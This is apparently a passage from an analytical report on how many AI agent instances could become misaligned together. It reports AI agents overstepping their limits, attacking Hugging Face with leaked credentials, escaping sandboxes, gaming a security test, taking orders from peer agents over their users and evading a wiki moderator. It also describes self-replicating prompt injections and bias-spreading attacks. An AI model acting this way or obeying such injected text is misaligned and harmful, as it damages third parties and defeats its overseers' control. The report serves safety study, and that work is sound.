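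In the simplest example, a user asks an assistant to answer an email and book an appointment. The email contains an instruction to write in a different language and to quote the whole message in the reply, supposedly for technical reasons. The assistant follows the instruction, so its reply carries it to whoever reads the reply next.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes more damaging cases. A fake system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A fake compaction note led another to remove a security scan from a script that builds software. A series of Slack messages gradually drew a third away from its user's task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

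An attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, found the email and file attacks, which worked on internal research versions of the same model. In the Slack case, the attacker was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the target was also GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained the full GPT-Red with as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, but these examples evidently did not depend on an attacker trained at that scale.

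As Cross reports, OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls, and its examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents infecting one another. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals when it attacks models in training, and expects future models to resist self-replication better. It has apparently not published how often the attacks succeed, which is needed to estimate b.

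In the email example, a reply usually goes to one person, so each carrier would create only one new carrier even if every assistant obeyed and every recipient had an assistant. The trigger would persist, but the number of carriers would not grow. Since some assistants will refuse and many people read their own mail, the trigger would soon die out. (If the sender is the attacker, the first reply goes back to the attacker.) The attack on files is more worrying because many agents can read the same file. If twenty agents read an infected file and one in ten obeys and copies the trigger into another file with as many readers, the number of carriers doubles at each step.

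### Biases that travel without instructions

Warning agents about messages that include a request to be passed on is useless if the messages contain no such request. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker et al., 2026) examined such a case, which relies on an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers exposed one agent to carefully chosen tokens that gave it a bias, such as a preference for a certain animal. The agents it later talked to about harmless subjects picked up some of the same bias, without either side detecting it.

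The bias weakened as it passed from agent to agent, which limits how far it can spread. If each hop kept half of it, about 3% would remain after five hops. Text that agents copy word for word doesn't weaken this way. Even a small bias can still matter when many agents share it, as with the shopping agents. But a preference among animals is harmless, and a complicated misaligned goal is much harder to pass on this way.

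Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle trigger of this sort might work on Sonnet 4.6, which rejected everything they tried. Their search was unlikely to find one because the model that wrote the prompts nearly always stated the urge to spread explicitly.

### Moltbook and other agents on the open internet

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, provides the best evidence from outside the laboratory. At its peak it connected tens of thousands of agents, and many of its users tried to start something that would spread from agent to agent.

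Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. Removing one spam campaign left about 700,000. A keyword search for phrases typical of self-spreading messages narrowed these to 35,000, and Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of them, by roughly 400 authors, as real attempts at something like a mind virus. The team then looked for later posts that shared links, wording or general meaning with those 2,000.

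Some clusters of posts looked like outbreaks at first, but in nearly every one a few accounts had written almost everything. The most prominent attempt was an invitation to post in a particular forum, with instructions to remember this rule and attach the invitation to all future posts. Seven accounts with closely matching schedules, probably all run by one person, produced most of the posts. Some other agents followed the instructions but stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so the message had apparently never spread beyond agents that read it directly from those accounts.

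A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception. More agents joined in, and they continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down. Its installation command also overwrote an agent's SOUL.md file with the religion's teachings. But fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents. The religion had also become a popular joke among humans, so some agents may have joined because their owners told them to.

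This rough search covered only public posts, and its keywords would have missed a trigger that spread without an explicit request to copy it. Still, if open requests to copy a message worked well on agents in general, the attempts on Moltbook should have produced at least one obvious success.

A laboratory test gives some idea of why they didn't. The team built a small copy of Moltbook and ran its search there, but the method that had worked in private conversations failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, other posts competed for their attention, and those that did repost the trigger weakened it so much that it didn't spread any further. Only one approach had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. It used an ordinary program to overwrite the SOUL.md file as soon as an agent ran an installation script, so the agent didn't have to be persuaded to rewrite the file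 itself.

Infecting the first agent can be difficult too. Willison reports on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by emailing it. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a few lines of rules, including one against ever changing its own files because of an email. None of 6,000 attempts succeeded. The contestants weren't trying to make the agent forward anything, so the result is little evidence about spread. But if a trigger infected only one in several thousand of the agents that read it, each infected agent would have to pass it to thousands of others to keep it spreading.

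### How spread differs from broadcast

A trigger that agents pass to one another can start with very few instances but must succeed at every hop, whereas a broadcast, such as a mass email or a line in the system prompt, must reach many instances at the start but succeed only once with each. The chains in *Mind Viruses* had a success rate of about 50% per meeting. At that rate, a trigger passed along a single line of ten agents reaches the end about once in a thousand tries. If each infected agent instead met four clean ones per session, the number of newly infected agents would double every session and pass a million in about 20 sessions.

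Those 20 sessions would take nearly three weeks if agents met once a day, whereas a mass email can put a trigger in front of most of its readers within an hour. A stance that lasted ten minutes would be gone long before it reached the millionth agent. Spread between agents can therefore misalign many of them at once only if the trigger survives in files that they reload, or if they exchange messages very quickly.

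Running agents on different models limits a spreading trigger more than a broadcast one. If half the agents run on an immune model, a broadcast email misaligns half as many instances. A spreading trigger loses half of its opportunities at every hop, which can take it below the threshold. With b at 0.3 and g at 0.1, each carrier would create 1.5 new ones in a uniform population but only 0.75 in a half-immune one, and the outbreak would die out. With b at 0.8, more than three quarters of the agents would have to be immune for that to happen.

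A trigger is harder to remove once agents have passed it on, though. An operator can delete a bad line from a system prompt in one edit, but the copies that agents have made may be in thousands of files belonging to different people, with slightly different wording.

An attacker could first broadcast a message to a thousand agents, then let each of them pass it on to a few more. Shared message boards also combine broadcasting with passing messages on, because one agent's post can reach hundreds of others in a single step. On one such board in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents adopted one another's goals.

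## The 2026 message boards: hundreds of agents join one attack

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. The agents were taking a security test. OpenAI had intended each to work alone, but many had found a way to leave messages for one another. The attack is the closest known case to a real test of whether many instances can turn to the same misaligned behaviour at once.

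OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. There was far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and it made mistakes that they sometimes noticed late. The count of messages is therefore more reliable than figures that depend on judging what an agent was doing, such as the 700.

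### A test with tasks nobody had solved

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI runs the test to find out how well a model could hack, so it switches off the safeguards that block such work in its products. Under the instructions, an agent may use only the specified flaw, and any other method counts as a failure.

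Many of the tasks have no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of them the flaw does not give access to the flag. This was unintentional, since it is often hard to tell what a flaw makes possible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. (The lower figure may mean that models had passed some impossible tasks by cheating, because OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent had found it.)

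On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in parallel, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had not given the agents a way to communicate, but they all installed software from the same internal service, and they discovered that they could leave text there for others to read.

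### From a request for help to an attack

Late on 8 July, an agent concluded after hours of work that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same service, so it posted a request for ideas, unaware that a smaller board had appeared some hours earlier. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task.

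They could have submitted those flags and passed. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second check would examine how they got the flags and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not raise their scores.

On 9 July a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent began assigning work to others, mostly on ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and sent roughly a tenth of all the board's assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

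The next morning another agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. Agents aimed to find any records of earlier attempts at the test, or clues about the scoring, on the company's servers. Some spent the rest of 10 July asking for access to private datasets, with mixed results.

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials reported a first success against Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated it and posted about it on the board. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, a third agent gained much deeper access and began coordinating the rest. By then, the attack accounted for most of the board's traffic.

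At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including several of the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. Traffic fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had also broken out of their isolated environments, entered Hugging Face's internal systems and altered small parts of the records of their own runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production machines and downloaded four private code collections.

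### How an agent came to join

The transcripts follow a fairly regular pattern. An agent decides that its task is impossible and starts looking for another way to pass. While exploring the shared service, it comes across the messages. "We've found other agents!" one agent wrote in its reasoning. Some of the messages may come from agents with exactly the same task. The new agent then picks a name, introduces itself and takes on part of the work.

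When an agent reads about Hugging Face, it often recognises the problem. One agent noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the test server. Another wrote that breaking into outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

One of the agent's two reasons, the impossible task, was in its own instructions before it read any messages. It learned the other, that its peers were attacking Hugging Face, from the board.

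Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen access. A few refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes agents that read about the attack, called it clearly unethical and stayed out. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one.

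Messages on the board could also restrain agents. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited objections. Another replied that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea, even though both were already involved in hacking.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

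| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of the 100 agents wanted to pass a test. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

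Nothing in either account suggests that the agents sought lasting power. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks but seldom about hiding from people. Redwood Research expects AIs with short-term goals to take more risks because they have no later opportunity to wait for, and the agents' behavior resembles that of such AIs.

Their narrow goal still led them to seek broad access. Two thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or credentials in general, and some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather capabilities for what they called the "collective" or the "swarm". An observer who saw only their actions on 11 July might have found it hard to tell them from agents with a long-term plan. The difference would matter once the test was over, because an agent that only wanted to pass would then have little use for Hugging Face's servers.

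### Near-universal joining, and who was there to join

The main evidence that the board turned the agents is how many joined. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them, or at least 480, joined it. Agents that found the board during the attack also joined very quickly. A rate above 90% matches the worst results in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, although here no researcher had revised the text until it worked.

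That figure probably overstates how readily agents joined, because the 533 are unlikely to include agents that read a few messages and went back to their tasks. Over the whole period, about 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board, or 58%, took part in the attack. This second figure understates how readily agents joined, because the 1,200 include agents whose runs ended before there was an attack to join. Some of the 700 may also have helped only briefly.

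Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most 6% of them used it and at most 3.5% joined the attack. Of the five links, uptake was very high and reach was low. The low reach was not due to chance, because agents mostly came to the board by looking for a way to cheat.

### Goals that came from other agents

OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as one of the four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident. In the clearest example, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no more right to give permission than the first did.

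Stronger evidence comes from agents that gave up their own chances to help the group. Some experiments could reveal to the board how the test worked but would probably ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. When one agent tried to delay, another urged it to honour its commitment because the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent appears to have agreed after reasoning that the information would be valuable to many.

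An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this unless it had nothing to lose. Many of the volunteers believed they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag and assumed that the imaginary second check would fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, then decided after some prodding: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The sacrifices do suggest concern for other agents, but the volunteers gave up less than it seems.

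OpenAI had also trained these models to work together in some settings, using an official tool that lets an agent hand parts of a task to others. An agent trained this way might treat a peer's message as a legitimate assignment. Wijk and colleagues mention this explanation but did not investigate it.

### The impossible task and the training

The agents on the board had a second cause in common, the difficulty of their tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved. Those tasks make up only 22% of the test, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that could do more reasoning were also more likely to take part, presumably because an agent that has failed for longer tries stranger things.

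The 90% therefore comes from a selected group of instances, not a random sample. The agents that came to the board had the same unsolvable problem, had probably already started looking for a way to cheat, and had plenty of budget left. If OpenAI had removed the 198 tasks, agents with the same weights might have written very little on the same service.

Training had prepared the agents for both the cheating and the communication. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for shortcuts. Some shortcuts earned a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with agents overextending their legitimate training in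 teamwork.

Agents had used an earlier message board before the July one. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note on the internal service asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began replying. OpenAI trained the internal model while this earlier board was in use.

In May, agents in a different experiment had already used Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet while looking for a missing file. The July agents could therefore have thought of Hugging Face as a target without reading about it, but hundreds of them probably would not have done so on the same morning.

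The order of events in July is also evidence against a simple trigger. The credentials were on the board from the morning of 10 July, but for most of a day only a minority of agents used them. Nearly all joined after the first success. On 11 July they learned that an attack could work, which would matter most to an agent that already wanted what was on the servers. Telling agents that an attack can work is different from giving a well-behaved instance a new goal.

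A rough comparison between the two models is further evidence that the weights mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that a simple search linked to the board (122 of 1,196), but only about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. This suggests that it was less prone to join than the internal model, although both percentages are approximate and the Sol agents may have differed in other ways, such as their budgets.

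Most plausibly, the impossible tasks and the training led the agents to the board, where the messages directed them all to one target. Without those messages, there would probably still have been a good deal of scattered cheating and perhaps a few separate attempts on Hugging Face. Instead, hundreds of agents attacked it within hours. The incident is therefore good evidence that a shared text can direct many instances toward the same goal, but weaker evidence that it can corrupt instances that were behaving well. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is self-serving, but it fits the facts.

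An experiment could separate these causes by giving some fresh copies of the model solvable tasks and the original board, and giving others impossible tasks and a board that never mentions Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and it would be hard to run on the original model, which OpenAI deactivated and locked away after the incident.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, and agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company doesn't say whether those agents also had a busy message board to read. If the result holds when they do, the prompt and software that OpenAI already had could have prevented most of the attack.

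### What the numbers added

A large group of agents with a shared board has an advantage in searching, because only one agent has to succeed. Suppose each of 500 agents has a 1% chance of discovering something. The chance that at least one does is over 99%, and once it posts the result, all 500 have it. The attack advanced this way, with one agent finding the credentials and the first weakness and another gaining deeper access.

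Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments would have been pointless for a lone agent because its run would have ended before the results arrived.

The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others were confident they had worked out when their machines would restart, but the next restart proved them wrong. Despite their work on the scorer, the agents had not found a general way past the second check by 13 July, and they never learned that there was no second check.

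Even so, the agents drifted apart less than Hägele and colleagues' experiments on long tasks might suggest. Hundreds of them kept to a few related projects for about three days. But they were exchanging messages the whole time, and a few coordinators kept handing out work. Copies that had read the same text and then worked in isolation might well have diverged much sooner.

### What persisted

The incident involved both many agents and persistent misalignment, so numbers did not have to make up for a lack of persistence. Because many runs lasted for days, an agent that joined on the morning of 11 July could keep attacking until its run ended. The agents could therefore be misaligned at the same time without the close timing that the ten-minute email assistants needed.

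The board also preserved agents' work after their runs ended. The founder passed its notes to a successor, and old messages stayed readable. A message passed from agent to agent keeps spreading only if each reader infects more than one other. A post on the board did not depend on this, because it could reach everyone who visited.

According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the service, and used them to regain high-level access to parts of OpenAI's systems. These agents were in a separate evaluation and may have had their own reasons to want access, so it is unclear whether they also picked up a goal from the earlier agents.

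OpenAI had already removed the text once, as a side effect of a repair. After agents overloaded the service on 4 July, the company rebuilt it, which erased the earlier message board. The responders did not understand what the board was or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new board. Deleting the offending lines ended Grok's outburst in 2025, but here the behaviour returned within about a day of the restart, without any of the old messages to prompt it. It must have come largely from the weights and the tasks, which OpenAI had kept.

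Ending the runs did more, because the attack lost most of its workforce and its coordinators when so many agents stopped on 12 July. Traffic never returned to its earlier level during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, though part of the decline may have come from the agents' failure to find anything useful about the scorer. Some of the remaining agents still obtained administrator credentials for the internal service on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, a delay discussed in *Noticing and stopping a failure that hits many instances at once*. It began stopping the test's active runs that day and moved to block the test entirely on 20 July.

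### The German wiki

In early September 2026 a group of independent researchers, the Nightingale Collective, reported that agents had also used DseWiki as a message board. DseWiki was a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The number of agents may be different, because an agent could use several names or share one with others.

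The agents were trading answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They also discussed how to get around their restrictions and how to attack the wiki or pose as its moderators. As in the early days of the July board, agents on separate tasks were helping one another to cheat.

Accounts of how long this lasted range from six weeks to two months, mostly because they count from different events. tbreak reports that agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In the timeline given by Willison, activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and fell to zero on 22 June. A last flurry on a different topic came on 1 and 2 July, just under six weeks after the first successful edit and seven and a half weeks after the first attempt. Accounts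 of the number of edits also vary, and The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* cites Reuters' figure of more than 15,000.

A human moderator began deleting the agents' pages on 2 June. On 19 June the agents noticed that someone was working through the pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. They were deliberately preserving their shared text, whereas the July board lasted mainly because nobody removed it. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, the shutdown stopped almost all the activity at once, which nearly three weeks of deleting pages had not done.

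Whether OpenAI knew about the wiki is disputed. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports that, according to the researchers, OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site after the agents began posting. Such visits would not prove that the employees understood what they saw. OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing the incident. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress. OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw activity on the internal board in late May, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognise its significance.

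Volunteers soon found more sites, and a later article in Fortune (2026) reports 12. Researchers believe the agents responsible were a different group from the Hugging Face attackers, because the agents on these sites had permission to use the web. But the timing suggests a common origin in training. Agents first tried to edit the German wikis on 11 May, and the first note asking for help on OpenAI's internal service dates from 12 May.

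Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, argues that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate, which may make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals together. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but Anthropic's agents have done something similar. The law firm Steptoe describes a case that OpenAI's training can't explain, in which agents in separate runs of a UK AISI security test, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5, turned a public code project into a message board for later agents. The wiki, by contrast, shows that agents can share a board and post thousands of messages without launching an attack on the scale of July's, even when they are already cheating.

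## What many briefly misaligned instances could do together

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had days to work and could read one another's messages. Assistants that become misaligned for ten minutes, each in a separate inbox, have neither advantage. They could still do a lot of damage if every copy did the same simple thing, such as deleting files. A project with many steps that depend on one another would be much harder for them, and some shared goals would put the copies in conflict.

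### Harm that adds up without coordination

Suppose the hidden instruction in the marketing email tells assistants to delete their users' documents, and 2,500 of the 5 million obey. The assistants don't need to know about each other, and it hardly matters whether they delete the documents in the same minute or over a week. Each assistant needs only a few seconds, so it also hardly matters that its misaligned stance is gone ten minutes later. The harm from bad advice adds up in much the same way, except that people can ignore the advice.

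Many assistants that are misaligned briefly can do almost as much of this kind of harm as one that stays misaligned for a long time. But the total harm is limited to what one assistant can do to one user, multiplied by the number of assistants. If most of the users have backups, 2,500 deletions are an expensive nuisance.

Some harms grow faster than the number of instances. A bank can easily pay when one customer's agent withdraws $10,000. If 100,000 agents do the same on one afternoon, the bank has to find $1 billion, and it may fail. Selling shares can have a similar effect. Suppose each fall in a share's price leads agents to sell enough to cause another fall, k times as large. An initial fall of 1% then grows to

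total fall = 1% × (1 + k + k² + …) = 1% / (1 − k).

With k at 0.8, the price drops by 5%. If half as many agents react, k is 0.4 and the price drops by only 1.7%. Once k reaches 1, the selling continues until somebody else buys.

The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI-based trading could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, came close to describing a shared trigger in her speech *Agents of change* (2026), warning that agents may "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers", as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. The Bank's November 2026 assessment adds that autonomous agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according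 to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The Bank thinks this could happen even if every agent works as intended, so its warnings are more about correlation than misalignment. Misaligned agents might be worse. Ordinary selling slows when the price falls low enough to attract buyers, some of which may be agents too. But agents that a trigger caused to sell at any price would not switch to buying.

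So far the danger is mostly theoretical, because few financial firms let agents act freely. In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that humans controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These percentages are shares of firms and don't measure how much money the agents handle. The Bank is also working on Project Logos, which uses simulated markets to study agents acting as portfolio managers.

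The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists market correlations as one of four vulnerabilities that AI could amplify. ShareCafe reports that the Board found limited evidence that AI-driven correlations were affecting markets. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Board also surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collect data on such correlations.

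Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the market contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a salient risk. Their worries included cyberattacks and a stock market decline after disappointing AI earnings. Fed governor Michael Barr added herd-like trading to the list.

Identical weights are only one possible cause of herding. Agents on different models will sell together if their owners have told them to sell after a 10% fall. Identical weights probably matter more when agents have to interpret something, such as a convincing fake report about a bank. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025) ranks the use of similar models third among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers.

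### 5,000 agent-hours and a job that takes 51 hours

A thousand agents working for five hours put in 5,000 agent-hours, about as much as one person does in two and a half years of full-time work. Whether they can finish a joint project in that time depends on how much of it has to happen in order. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up. If a fraction f of the work must happen in sequence and n agents divide the rest perfectly, then

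speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n).

If f, the sequential share of a job, is 5%, extra agents can make the job at most 20 times faster. A job that would take one agent 1,000 hours would still take at least 50 hours, because those hours are sequential and extra agents can shorten only the other 950.

| Agents | Hours to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 145 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 59.5 | 16.8 |
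| 1,000 | 51 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 20 |

The thousand agents have more than enough agent-hours for this job, but it would take them about 51 hours and they have five. They could finish a 1,000-hour job in that time only if no more than about four hours of the work had to be done sequentially.

The ten-minute assistants are much more limited. If 5% of the work is sequential, 1,000 of them can do only as much in ten minutes as one agent could do in about 3.3 hours. With 50,000 assistants, that figure rises by less than four minutes.

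However, Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, and some jobs can grow with the number of agents while the sequential part stays the same. If each agent needs an hour to prepare and can then search software for security flaws, 1,000 agents can do 4,000 hours of searching in a five-hour window. Scanning documents for passwords and writing thousands of phishing emails are also easy to divide among agents, because no piece depends on another.

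Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents received the same prompt, asking them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects, and could coordinate through a forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents that each had their own part of the code to search found 21 using 6.5 million.

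The forum helped less than these totals suggest. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Agents that cannot talk to one another may therefore lose little in this kind of work, if something stops them all from searching the same place. In the test, the researchers divided up the code for the independent agents, but copies misaligned by a stray email would have nobody to do that.

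Building one thing together went much worse. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a fantasy game. The games were bad, and giving the agents roles or a chief executive made little difference. Larger groups got a smaller share of their changes accepted into the common code, especially with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents running on these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Amdahl's law leaves out the extra work of fitting the pieces together, so for a job like this even the times in the table are optimistic.

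Many harmful plans also depend on the outside world. A fraudster has to wait for the victim to answer, a bank transfer may take a day to clear, and a website may block an account after five wrong passwords. More agents can approach more victims, but they cannot make any one victim reply sooner. If an assistant sends a fraudulent message during its ten misaligned minutes and the victim replies the next morning, the instance that reads the reply will probably be behaving normally and may even warn the victim.

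Brief misalignment therefore suits attacks made up of many short, separate attempts. In an attack where one success opens the way for the next step, the other instances need a way to learn of that success, such as the July message board.

### Choosing the same plan without a channel

People can sometimes coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices work because each person expects the other to find them obvious, even though they are no better in themselves than the alternatives. Game theorists call such an option a focal point.

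Copies of a model have an extra advantage, because they may choose alike without thinking about one another at all. If each copy independently picks option i with probability pᵢ, two copies match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Two copies that each pick at random from 100 equally likely plans would choose the same one 1% of the time. If each copy instead had a 60% chance of picking one particular plan, the two would match at least 36% of the time, and in a large group about 60% of the copies would be working on that plan.

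Anthropic saw roughly that much agreement by accident. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". When the researchers asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject.

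These agents were not trying to match each other, which suggests that copies could do better if they tried, by choosing the plan the others would find most obvious. But the agents also had nearly identical contexts, which suggests that real assistants, whose contexts differ, would match less well. Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, though still much less than people in the same situation.

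Agents that act alike do not necessarily succeed, as two games in the same series illustrate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others whatever they do, but all of them lose if everyone betrays. Claude agents that played it repeatedly and could communicate settled on the same strategy, then all betrayed at the same time, which ruined their scores. An agent that expected its copies to choose exactly as it did would have had a good reason to cooperate.

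In the other game, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's prices.

The pricing result is the more worrying of the two, because the agents reached an outcome that served them all and harmed their customers. But they had many rounds and could see one another's prices, which in effect gave them a slow way to communicate. Assistants in separate inboxes usually get no such feedback, so they would have to find the right plan on the first try.

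A plan that needs different roles is harder still for copies that cannot communicate. If a job has 1,000 parts and each of 1,000 agents picks one at random, about 37% of the parts get no agent, while others get two or three. If the agents keep picking at random, they need seven or eight rounds to cover every part. Language models are also poor at choosing randomly. If 60% of the agents picked the same part, as with the branch name, 600 agents would be doing work that needs only one.

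Agents could avoid this by using something that differs between their contexts, such as the last three digits of the user's account number. But they would all have to think of the same rule, so the rule itself would have to be a focal point. A person who wrote the trigger could state the rule in it, which would give a deliberate attack a large advantage over an accidental failure.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they began sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents were trying to get work done, but because they made the same choice, they mostly got in one another's way. If they had been trying to block the system, they would have succeeded without communicating.

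### When "my task" means a different thing in each copy

Instances can have the same goal and still work toward different results if the goal contains what philosophers call an indexical, a word such as "I", "my" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it. For example, if a trigger leaves 1,000 instances with the goal "finish my task by any means", each will try to finish a different task.

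| Shared stance | What it refers to | Do the efforts add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Finish my task | A different task in each instance | Only by coincidence |
| Keep myself running | Each instance's own process | No, if computing power is scarce |
| Stop the replacement of my model | The same weights for all | Yes |
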